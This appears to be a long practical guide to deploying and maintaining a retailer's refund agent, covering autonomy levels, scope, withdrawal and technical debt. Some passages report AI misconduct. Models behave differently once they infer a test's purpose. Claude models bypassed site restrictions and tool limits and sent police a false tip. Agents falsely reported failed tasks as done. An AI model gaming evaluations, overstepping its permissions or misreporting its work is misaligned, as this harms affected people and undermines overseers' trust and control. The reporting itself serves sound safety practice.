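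The retailer can't skip the trial just because an agent scores well in tests, since agents may behave better or worse in live use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with their behavior in similar decisions in live use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved it substantially in the other. A test score can therefore depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose, and the retailer has no standard correction to apply.

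Software should enforce the new limit at every step. Salesforce, which sells a platform for building business agents, gives a useful example of a bank transfer in its guide for software architects. The transfer tool is hidden from the model until ordinary code has checked the details and the amount. The guide warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks the tool.

To use that pattern, the retailer would need to stop the example agent from offering to split a transfer that is over the limit into several smaller ones, because the retailer's limit per order is meant to prevent this. The retailer's code would also need to lock the refund tool after each payment. The platform doesn't hide a tool after the agent has used it, so the agent may otherwise pay twice.

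Independent action may not be worth the risk even if the agent passes. Suppose approving a prepared refund costs $2 of staff time, compared with $6 for a full handover. The first step, in which the agent only suggests refunds, then saves $1,200 a week. Independent action saves $1,800, but the weekly reviews cost about $125 and a 1% error rate would cost another $660, which leaves about $1,000. If the staff who approve suggested refunds catch nine errors in ten, independent action is cheaper only when the agent's error rate is below about 0.8%. A retailer that isn't confident of that should stay with suggestions.

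### Levels of autonomy and certificates

The three steps change how much a person is involved, while the model and its abilities stay the same. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision of this kind. A capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple. They define five levels by the role of the agent's user:

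| Level | User's role | How the retailer could handle a $220 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator (here, the person who directs the work) | An employee runs the case and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the steps, and the employee can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the case and asks the employee for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares the refund and needs approval to pay it |
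| 5 | Observer | The agent pays; the employee can read the log and switch the agent off |

The scheme does not fit customer service perfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at the retailer is the customer. Customers should not approve their own refunds, so "user" has to mean the supervising employee here. The levels also do not account for the size of the possible loss. The capped trial and independent action are both level 5 for the refunds the agent pays, though one has twice the weekly ceiling of the other.

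A level means little unless its scale is named. *Defining AI Agents* describes other scales that grade agents by task performance, or by the agent's role instead of the user's. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, sets out six levels of control that run in the opposite direction, from a model that chooses its own actions at level 1 to a fixed script at level 6.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with a written argument and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A change to the model, prompts, tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to apply again, though minor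 updates might get a faster review.

A certificate could show a retailer that the agent it buys asks for approval before it pays, but not that the refunds are correct, since an agent can ask every time and still propose the wrong amount. Certification would also be slow and expensive because the retailer edits the agent's instructions and tools most weeks.

Another problem is that the proposed test measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on its ability, while the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without asking. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass rate. If it fails, a person gives it more and more help until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. A capable agent built to seek approval for every payment could therefore pass alone and receive the wrong level. Feng and colleagues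 present all this as an early idea and report no trial of it.

Certification schemes can also demand more evidence as an agent's autonomy increases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each increase. This is a design requirement, not a finding, and the paper leaves engineers to set the numbers. The retailer's plan follows the same principle. It requires 600 cases and an error limit of about 0.8% before the trial, then 1,200 cases and a limit of 0.5% before the agent acts independently.

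### Whether narrow scopes waste capable models

People who favour broad scopes can point to the retailer's log. Staff handle 620 exchanges a week, at a cost of $3,720, although a current model can probably follow a one-page exchange policy. Human involvement can even make results worse. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a person checking very complex information may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

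Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* compares an agent to a new intern, who starts with a script and gets more freedom after proving reliable. On this view, a company that never gives its agent more freedom is paying for abilities it doesn't use.

The argument for narrow scopes is that a generally capable model doesn't necessarily know a company's rules or follow them. In the handbook tests by Panavas and colleagues, even the best model failed most of the tasks. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent was ready to sign an illegal contract for onions. Such mistakes are hard to predict from a benchmark of general ability.

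The comparison with an intern also fails when the supplier replaces the agent's model, because an intern with a year of good work remains the same person. The old model's record doesn't show how well the new one will work, so the retailer may have to limit the agent to making suggestions again.

Both sides are partly right, because a model's general ability is a good reason to test it on a new task, but the test is still necessary. Testing the agent on 400 exchanges, at five minutes each, would cost about $1,000 in staff time. If the agent could then handle even half of the exchanges, it would save that much within a week. A narrow scope is wasteful when nobody checks whether it could be wider, so the retailer should use its handover log to choose the next task to test.

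Companies seem to have extended agents' autonomy slowly so far. Fortune (2025) reports on interviews covering 180 companies. About half were still experimenting with agents, 25% were moving prototypes into regular work, 13% were scaling them up and the remaining 12% hadn't started. None had reached fully autonomous AI. In a Gartner survey covered by CIO Dive, only 13% of technology leaders believed their organisation had the right governance for agents.

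These figures count companies by stage or opinion and are at least partly out of date. They can't show whether operators raise a particular limit after good evidence or simply after a few months without complaints. The retailer could get better evidence by logging each permission it adds, the number of cases it had reviewed by then and the error rate at the time. If approval times fall from two minutes to ten seconds while the limit keeps rising, the increases are probably due more to familiarity than to evidence.

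### Three companies that pulled back

Salesforce found that an agent it had built to quiz its own sales staff drifted. Some days it asked about what sellers needed to know, and on others it asked about a technical detail from a 50-page paper. Customers of its platform had a related problem, because the model chose every step and could do the same task in different ways. In October, Salesforce (2025) announced a scripting language that lets developers hard-code some steps and leave others to the model. The new system became generally available in February 2026. Madhav Thattai, a Salesforce executive, told Salesforce Ben, a site for users of the company's software, that 90% consistency isn't good enough in fields such as finance and healthcare.

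Salesforce's own support agent began with broad instructions to be helpful and recommended competitors' software to customers. Salesforce then narrowed the agent's scope too far by banning any mention of another company's product, which made it useless to people who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The final version replaced the ban with an instruction that depends on the model's judgement, telling the agent to act in the customer's interest "while maintaining your identity as a Salesforce employee".

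Salesforce, which sells the remedy, reports that both agents worked well afterwards but gives no error rate from before or after the changes. The support agent's case is still a useful warning that a retailer should test whether narrowing an agent's scope also blocks useful work. If the retailer banned all mention of refunds over $100, its agent couldn't tell a customer that a person would handle their refund.

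In February 2024 Klarna, a payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Finextra reports that the company compared this to the work of 700 employees. Klarna had cut its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 within a year by not replacing people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce it to 2,000. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality".

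Klarna then began a pilot in which people log in remotely to answer customers. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. This was only a partial return to human service. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first", and Siemiatkowski said the change didn't necessarily mean rehiring on a large scale, according to ITPro.

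The scope of Klarna's assistant may not have narrowed. It was still handling two-thirds of inquiries during the pilot, the same share as in its first month, and Klarna hoped the new workers would replace a few thousand outsourced human agents. According to company figures reported by Customer Experience Dive, response times had improved by 82% and repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the assistant's launch. These figures cover the assistant rather than the pilot, and they suggest that service had improved, while the chief executive was saying it had become worse. A retailer in this position should have staff judge a sample of conversations handled by the agent and by people before it decides how much work to move back to people.

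Anthropic withdrew a tool instead of a task. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

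In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company had already tried a narrower remedy after earlier, more serious security incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a filter would not obviously stop an agent that has permission to use the web from filling in the wrong form.

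Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but that judgment covers only the harm before the change. The benefit of the change is fairly certain, since an evaluation with no internet connection can't submit a form to the police. Evaluations without the live web may reveal less about how a model behaves on it, though how much less is unknown. The retailer could similarly remove the refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions, which takes minutes and leaves most of the agent's work intact.

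### Pressures that distort the decision

Klarna's staff cuts show how a company can count on savings before it has the evidence to support them. Suppose the retailer's budget for next year assumes that the agent will pay refunds up to $500 from January. If the trial reaches its seventh wrong refund in December, narrowing the agent's scope will look like a budget overrun, and the support manager will have a reason to argue that two of the seven were borderline. The retailer can reduce this pressure by budgeting for the savings only after the agent has acted independently for three months. It should also have someone outside the support team decide which refunds were wrong.

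A company may also lose the ability to take work back from the agent. Suppose the retailer keeps eight support staff, enough for the 3,000 weekly handovers. If it withdraws the agent, the other 7,000 conversations will take 700 hours of staff time a week, which requires more than 17 additional full-time workers. Hiring and training them could take months, and Klarna had paused hiring for more than a year before it changed course. The eight remaining staff may be out of practice at ordinary returns, because the agent has been handling them.

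The retailer could have staff handle a random 5% of the conversations the agent would normally finish. These 350 conversations a week would take 35 hours and cost about $1,050. Handling them would keep the staff's skills current and let the retailer compare the agent's work with theirs, but it wouldn't supply the 17 people needed to replace the agent if it were withdrawn. To cover that work, the retailer needs an arrangement with temporary workers, perhaps like the remote staff in Klarna's pilot, and a plan to answer only urgent cases for the first few weeks.

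Permissions tend to accumulate because people complain when a missing permission stops work, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until the agent misuses it. For example, the retailer might end the $500 trial by editing the agent's instructions without lowering the limit in the payment system. If a new model doesn't follow the instruction six months later, a payment above the intended limit will still go through.

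If a permission has an expiry date, someone must act to keep it rather than to remove it. The $500 permission could lapse after the eight-week trial unless the heads of finance and returns renew it, much as the payroll agent in Singapore's framework needs a new credential each month. Every quarter, the retailer could also list the tools the agent hasn't used for 90 days and remove them. It should first check the list for tools needed for seasonal work, or it may remove the Christmas gift tools in October.

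### Withdrawing the agent

The retailer should withdraw the agent completely if it can't find the cause of a serious fault, if no tested model is available when the supplier retires the present one, or if the agent costs more to supervise than it saves. The order of the steps matters:

1. Block payments and emails from the agent's accounts.
2. Send new conversations to staff, with a message that tells customers how long they may wait.
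3. List every open case, with any promise the agent made and any refund it has paid.
4. Give staff the cases with unpaid promises and approaching deadlines first.
5. Cancel the agent's credentials and scheduled tasks, but keep its logs, rules and test results.

If conversations stay open for an average of one day, about 1,430 will be open when the agent stops. At six minutes each, they will take 143 hours, almost half a week's work for eight people. A customer who wrote on day 29 shouldn't lose a refund because of that delay, so the retailer should treat the date of the first message as the date of the return request.

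The conditions for ending a suspension should also be written down before pressure to resume builds. When Anthropic reassigned teams in the summer of 2026, each had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The retailer's conditions might be a confirmed cause, a repaired version that passes every launch test, and two weeks of suggestions that include no forbidden refund. If the agent hasn't met them after three months, the retailer should end the deployment and hire permanent staff for the work, because temporary staff will otherwise be covering for an agent that may never return.

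## Keeping an agent maintainable through many changes

An agent in service may go through dozens of updates a year. Even if each update is sensible and passes its tests, the agent can become unreliable, because every update changes the conditions that earlier ones relied on.

### Technical debt

Technical debt, a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992, is the extra work that a quick fix creates later. A team saves time by skipping a test or copying some code, but then every later change takes longer and breaks more. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued from their experience at Google that machine learning adds its own kinds of technical debt. Engineers can usually divide ordinary software into parts and change one at a time, but a trained model mixes its inputs. Changing one input can alter how much the model relies on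 all the others, which they call the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

One of their examples is the correction cascade, in which a team fixes a model's errors by adding a second model that corrects the first, then a third that corrects the second. Eventually, improving the first model makes the whole system worse, because the later models still correct errors it no longer makes. Leftover code can be even more expensive. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

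Agents also have prompts, memory and tools to maintain. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for instructions that have no owner or tests, including phrases such as "do not apologize" whose purpose nobody remembers. These instructions seem self-explanatory because they are in plain English. Memory can carry old mistakes into new cases, and tools let an agent act on a misreading, for example by making a payment.

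### How small risks add up

Suppose the retailer's agent launched with 20 rules in its instructions and has 51 a year later. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict is:

n(n − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 rules and 1,275 for 51

The number of rules has grown about two and a half times, and the number of pairs of rules almost seven times. Most pairs can't conflict. A rule about gift cards, for example, has nothing to do with one about lost parcels. But somebody has to decide which pairs can, and testing every pair once, at five minutes each, would take 106 hours.

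Frequent updates have a similar effect. If each update independently has a 98% chance of leaving the protected tasks intact, the chance that nothing has broken after 24 updates is:

0.98^24 ≈ 0.62

A retailer that makes two such updates a month therefore has a 38% chance of breaking something within a year. If its tests catch three out of four faults before release, the risk per update falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of a break within a year falls to 11%. The risk probably isn't constant in practice, because an update can disturb more in an agent with 51 rules than in one with 20.

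Rules tend to accumulate. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked the instruction files of coding agents in 1,867 public software projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. Experiments can't easily replace that knowledge. If two rules prevent the same fault, it returns only when both are removed, so testing the rules one at a time would miss it. Testing every combination of just 20 rules would take more than a million experiments.

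### An error that survived eight versions

*Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifecycleSkillBench, a benchmark for studying how errors pass from one update to the next. It tests skills, which are stored procedures, tool rules and facts that an agent reuses. Each test event changes something in the agent's surroundings, such as the name of a field in a payment tool, and includes affected and protected tasks. The updated skill becomes the starting point for the next event.

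An update succeeds only if it meets four conditions together:

J = R · K · B · X

Each term is 1 or 0. R is 1 if every affected task works after the update, and K is 1 if every protected task still works. B is 1 if the agent follows all the rules that apply, and X is 1 if it produces every required output. A timeout or an unclear result counts as 0. The overall score is the average of J across all updates.

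When the retailer shortened its return window for electronics, condition R required the agent to decline a return of headphones on day 20, and condition K required it to keep refunding coats. B would include the $100 limit, and X would include the confirmation email or handover note. If an update process met each of these four conditions 95% of the time, independently, it would meet all four 81% of the time.

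The agent also gets no credit under the formula for obeying a rule by doing nothing. In one of the benchmark's examples, a company cuts the maximum number of passengers per booking from five to one, and a customer wants to book for three. Refusing would comply with the new policy, but if the policy permits separate bookings, the agent succeeds only by making three of them.

Yuan and colleagues then compared two ways of maintaining a skill over four 16-step sequences. One method had a model rewrite the whole skill at every step. The other edited only the entries a change affected and checked any entries that depended on them. The local edits produced the correct state at all 64 steps, and the full rewrites did so at 56.

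All eight failures came from one error at step 8 of one sequence, when the rewriting model got a field wrong. The mistake persisted through step 15 and was saved in a rollback checkpoint, so returning to that version would not have removed it. Testing only the latest edit would have missed the damage. The retailer should therefore run its protected tasks before it marks a version as safe to return to, and keep at least one older, fully validated version.

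The sample is very small because the 64 steps belong to four sequences in which each state depends on the one before. A fairer summary is one error in four sequences against none. The comparison used only one model, Qwen3.7-Plus. The local method also had a repair step and restored old checkpoints directly, while the other method had to write them out again, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of local editing. The scores compare stored states and don't measure J. An agent can pass that kind of check and still mislead a customer. In a separate test, an agent changed the database correctly but reported the wrong savings.

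The difference in token use was clearer, with the local method using 42,225 tokens and the rewrites 958,833. In another test, the researchers prepared 16 versions of an update, only one of which was right. A simple check for mismatched tool and field names caught 12 of the 15 wrong versions before any task ran. This cut the number of test runs from 32 to 8 without changing any decisions.

### When experience makes an agent worse

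An agent's memory can cause trouble even if every entry was correct when the agent wrote it. *Experience Rot* used a small calendar, task list and mail service, each built in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expected a field called "attendees" and the other expected "guests". If an agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request and stored a meeting with no participants.

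Some agents first completed a similar task themselves, then did a final task on either the same version or the other one, without any warning of the change. A comparison group did only the final task. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, the comparison group succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the same version raised that to 100%, while outdated experience lowered it to 23%.

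Even with full documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The agents with outdated experience had largely stopped looking things up. Some wrote "attendees" although the tool's current definition, which was in front of them, listed "guests". In 347 of 348 failed runs with full documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

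More experience made the problem worse, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Memory files, retrieved notes and saved scripts all caused the same kind of failure, though less often than a continuing conversation did.

The researchers tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Success with full documentation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | |
| Announce that the service has changed | 50% | Agents mostly carried on as before |
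| Tell the agent in its standing instructions to read the documentation | 29% | Agents obeyed in the earlier task but rarely in the final one |
| Put the same instruction next to the request | 99% | Success was only 25% if the documentation left out the answer |
| Tell the agent to check the stored result | 91% | It took more than twice as many model calls |
| Have the service return the stored record | 79% | Some agents received a wrong record and didn't correct it |

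The services were artificial, the tasks were short, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. One of them, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results without being told to and nearly always recovered. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a shop's agent would fail, but any agent that stores its past tool calls could plausibly fail for the same reason.

Suppose the retailer's payment supplier starts expecting amounts in cents instead of dollars. An agent with notes on hundreds of refunds sends "60" for a $60 return, pays the customer 60 cents and emails them that $60 is on its way. The payment system should report the amount it paid, and software should compare that amount with the price of the item before any email goes out.

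The retailer should let the agent remember facts about a case, such as a promise to a customer, but not how it called a tool. Erasing the agent's memory would be too drastic. When a task depended on information from an earlier one, such as who was on a review panel, agents without that information succeeded at most 10% of the time. Agents with outdated notes usually recalled such facts correctly but made the wrong tool call.

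### A new instruction for every complaint

A customer complains that the agent was cold, so staff add the instruction "be warm and understanding". A week later the agent grants an exception to someone who pleads for one, so staff add "never make exceptions". Then it refuses a return that the rules allow, and staff add another instruction. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) calls this pattern a prompt cascade. It resembles the older correction cascade, except that each correction takes a minute to write and seems harmless.

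*HarnessX* (2026) measured the effect in a system where one AI model repeatedly revised another's instructions and surrounding software. In simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the revising model added a reminder in each of five consecutive rounds. Compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder cut compliance to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing all the reminders.

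All six reminders had passed a release check that counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Such a check hides moderate declines. If an agent's success rate on a task falls from 90% to 70%, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 99% to 91%. The result comes from one run in one setting, so the sixth reminder has no special significance, but any check that requires only one success in two attempts has this weakness.

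People also prefer adding text to editing it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) examined rule files for AI coding tools and found that developers added text in about 69% of cases even when they meant to correct something. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) proposes first asking whether a mistake would plausibly recur in a different context. If it would, and an existing rule already covers the problem, the paper recommends sharpening that rule.

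The retailer could replay the disputed conversation 20 times before changing anything. If the agent behaves well in all 20, staff can apologise to the customer and leave the instructions unchanged. If the fault recurs, they should look for a rule to correct or a software check to add, and write a new instruction only if neither would work.

### When one agent's output is another's input

The same kind of instability can arise between agents. Suppose the retailer adds an intake agent that reads each message and passes the order details to the support agent. The intake agent counts the day of purchase as day 1, so its counts are one day too high. Staff notice and tell the support agent to subtract a day. Months later, someone fixes the intake agent. The support agent still subtracts a day, so it offers refunds on day 31. The refund check blocks the payments, but only after customers have read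 the offers.

The intake agent's improvement caused a problem for the support agent, which nobody had changed. Sculley and colleagues warned of this problem with inputs from other systems, because a model that has adapted to an error in its input can fail when the error disappears. They recommend using a frozen copy of the input until the team has tested the new version. The copy can become outdated, so it needs an end date.

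Agents that exchange free text are especially vulnerable. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that context can get lost between such agents because they have no explicit contract with each other. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a model upgrade that slightly changes the style of an output and repeatedly crashes the software that reads it. A changed meaning, like the corrected day count, is harder to notice than a crash because it causes no error message.

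The retailer should have its agents exchange named fields with fixed definitions, such as "days since purchase, where the day of purchase is day 0". It should also list every system that reads each field, including the finance team's weekly report. Whenever a field changes, the retailer must test everything on the list.

Long chains of agents are harder to maintain. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurance company whose agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. Each handoff added a delay and another way to fail, and a change to one step could require validating the whole chain again. They suggest redesigning such a workflow so that the agents work in parallel.

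### Freezing, scheduled releases and continuous adaptation

An operator can reduce these risks by changing the agent less often. Freezing it entirely keeps the baseline valid and makes faults easier to trace. But customers, company rules and tools keep changing, and eventually the supplier retires the model. A freeze works for a limited period, such as the weeks before Christmas, as long as staff can still make emergency corrections.

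At the other extreme, an agent can adapt continuously, which can bring large gains. *HarnessX* reports higher peak scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average, but these scores come from the same tasks used to make the improvements.

Improving an agent for new work can also make it much worse at its earlier work. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) used automated methods to improve a coding agent's instructions and tools for one type of work, then for another. With one method, the agent solved 94% of a sample of 50 repair tasks. After five more rounds to improve it at adding new features, it solved only 32% of the same tasks. When the second type of work was writing tests, the agent lost almost all of its ability to make repairs.

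The model never changed. Zhao and colleagues traced 87% of the failures to checks and reminders that suited only the new work, such as one that blocked any submission without a failing test. A retailer could cause the same problem by requiring a photograph before the agent closes any case, which makes sense for a broken phone but not for a question about delivery.

Keeping separate versions of an agent for different kinds of work can help. In another *HarnessX* experiment, a single version peaked at 73.8% and fell to 49.5% by the end of 15 rounds. A group of specialised versions, each improved separately, ended at its peak of 87.4%. The retailer could keep separate instructions for returns and delivery questions, as long as it tests how the agent chooses between them.

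Scheduled releases are a better default for the retailer, because one full set of tests can cover many changes. At $2,625 a run, testing would cost $136,500 a year with weekly releases, $31,500 with monthly releases and $10,500 with quarterly ones. Monthly releases are a reasonable compromise when staff want to change something most weeks. Product recalls and rule changes with a fixed start date can't always wait for the next release, so the retailer should release those separately and test the tasks they affect.

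If a release with ten edits fails its tests, staff can remove half the edits, rerun the failed cases and keep halving the group that contains the fault. This finds a single bad edit in at most four rounds. It may not work if two edits cause the fault only together.

Automated improvement can still fit this schedule. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) keeps each proposed version separate from the live one until it is accepted. The retailer could let a model propose edits all month, then test the best ones in the next release. The retailer should report results on new and old tasks separately, as *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) recommends.

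### Owners, reasons and expiry dates

Each rule should have one owner, who decides whether it stays. The retailer's scope record already lists owners for the refund limits, but the instructions that staff add after complaints need owners too. The record should also give the reason for each rule, the case that prompted it, the model version in use when it was added and a review date.

Recording why each instruction exists seems to greatly reduce unnecessary growth in a set of instructions. Chakrabarti had AI models maintain sets of instructions over 51 rounds, with only partial feedback on what the instructions had to achieve. Without notes on the reasons, the sets ended up 211% larger than a reference set. With notes, they were 1.4% larger and worked equally well. The agent that followed the instructions never saw the notes, so they didn't add to its workload. In the public projects, fewer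 than 1% of instructions recorded a reason.

Permissions should lapse unless their owners renew them. Restrictions should stay in force past their expiry date until their owners decide whether to keep them, because the shop would lose money if, for example, a ban on refunding gift cards lapsed by accident.

### Pruning, memory review and rebuilding

Some rules remain after the faults they were written to prevent have stopped occurring. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) recorded 118 agent failures in a personal collection of files over six weeks, then replayed five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without the fix. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the old failure did not occur even without the fix. The 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

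Three runs per condition are too few to justify deleting a rule, and two of the three tests didn't show whether the fix was still necessary. But at about 12 cents a session, the retailer could run a case 20 times with a rule and 20 times without it for less than $5, plus staff time to judge the results. It should remove rules one at a time and rerun the protected tasks, in case another rule depended on the one removed. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting instructions that matter for safety. At the retailer, those would include every rule about payments and personal data.

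Limiting the length of the instructions won't keep an agent maintainable by itself. When Aliabadi capped the main rule file, it shrank, but rules moved into other files and the total kept growing. The retailer should count all the text that instructs the agent, wherever it is stored.

Staff should review the agent's memory every month and whenever a rule or tool changes. They should delete notes that record tool calls or link refunds to good ratings, and correct any that contain an old rule. An AI auditor can help, but it isn't enough on its own. In Aliabadi's test, the best model found about half of the known outdated statements in one pass, and three passes together found 64%.

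Once a year, the retailer should also rebuild the instructions from its current rules, to remove leftovers that nobody thought to question. However, Chakrabarti found that instruction files grew faster after people rewrote them wholesale. In a small test on real projects, agents also met fewer requirements with the rewritten files (37.5%) than with the originals (42.1%), probably because the rewrites dropped rules that were still needed.

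The retailer can reduce that risk by rebuilding the agent from the scope record and the reasons for each rule, instead of asking a model to shorten the old text. It needs the rule owner's agreement to leave out any rule. It then runs the full tests on the rebuilt agent as a new candidate and keeps the old version available for rollback.

### A budget for upkeep

This work needs a budget, or staff will put it off whenever they are busy. A year's upkeep for the retailer might look like this, at $30 an hour:

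| Task | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Twelve monthly releases with full tests | $31,500 |
| Reviewing 95 live conversations a week | $12,350 |
| Reviewing 51 rules each quarter, at ten minutes a rule | $1,020 |
| Testing whether 12 old rules are still needed, with 40 runs each | $1,200 |
| Reviewing 200 stored notes a month, at a minute each | $1,200 |
| One rebuild, with 40 hours of work and a full test | $3,825 |
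| Total | $51,095 |

Upkeep costs about $980 a week, or ten cents per conversation. The agent saves 700 hours of staff time a week, worth $21,000, so upkeep takes less than 5% of the saving.

Hydari and colleagues recommend tracking such costs per completed transaction. They distinguish technical debt, which builds up, from what they call the stochastic tax, the recurring cost of keeping an unpredictable agent within acceptable limits. For a given period, the average tax is:

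tax = (evaluation + monitoring + retries + escalation + revalidation + delays + tokens + security) / completed transactions

Some of this cost remains however well a company maintains its agent. Handovers alone cost the retailer $18,000 a week, or $1.80 for each conversation it receives. A rise in one category of cost is more informative than the total. If revalidation costs double while the agent's tasks stay the same, the instructions have probably become harder to change safely, and the retailer should do the next rebuild sooner. If it can't afford the upkeep, it should give the agent fewer tasks.
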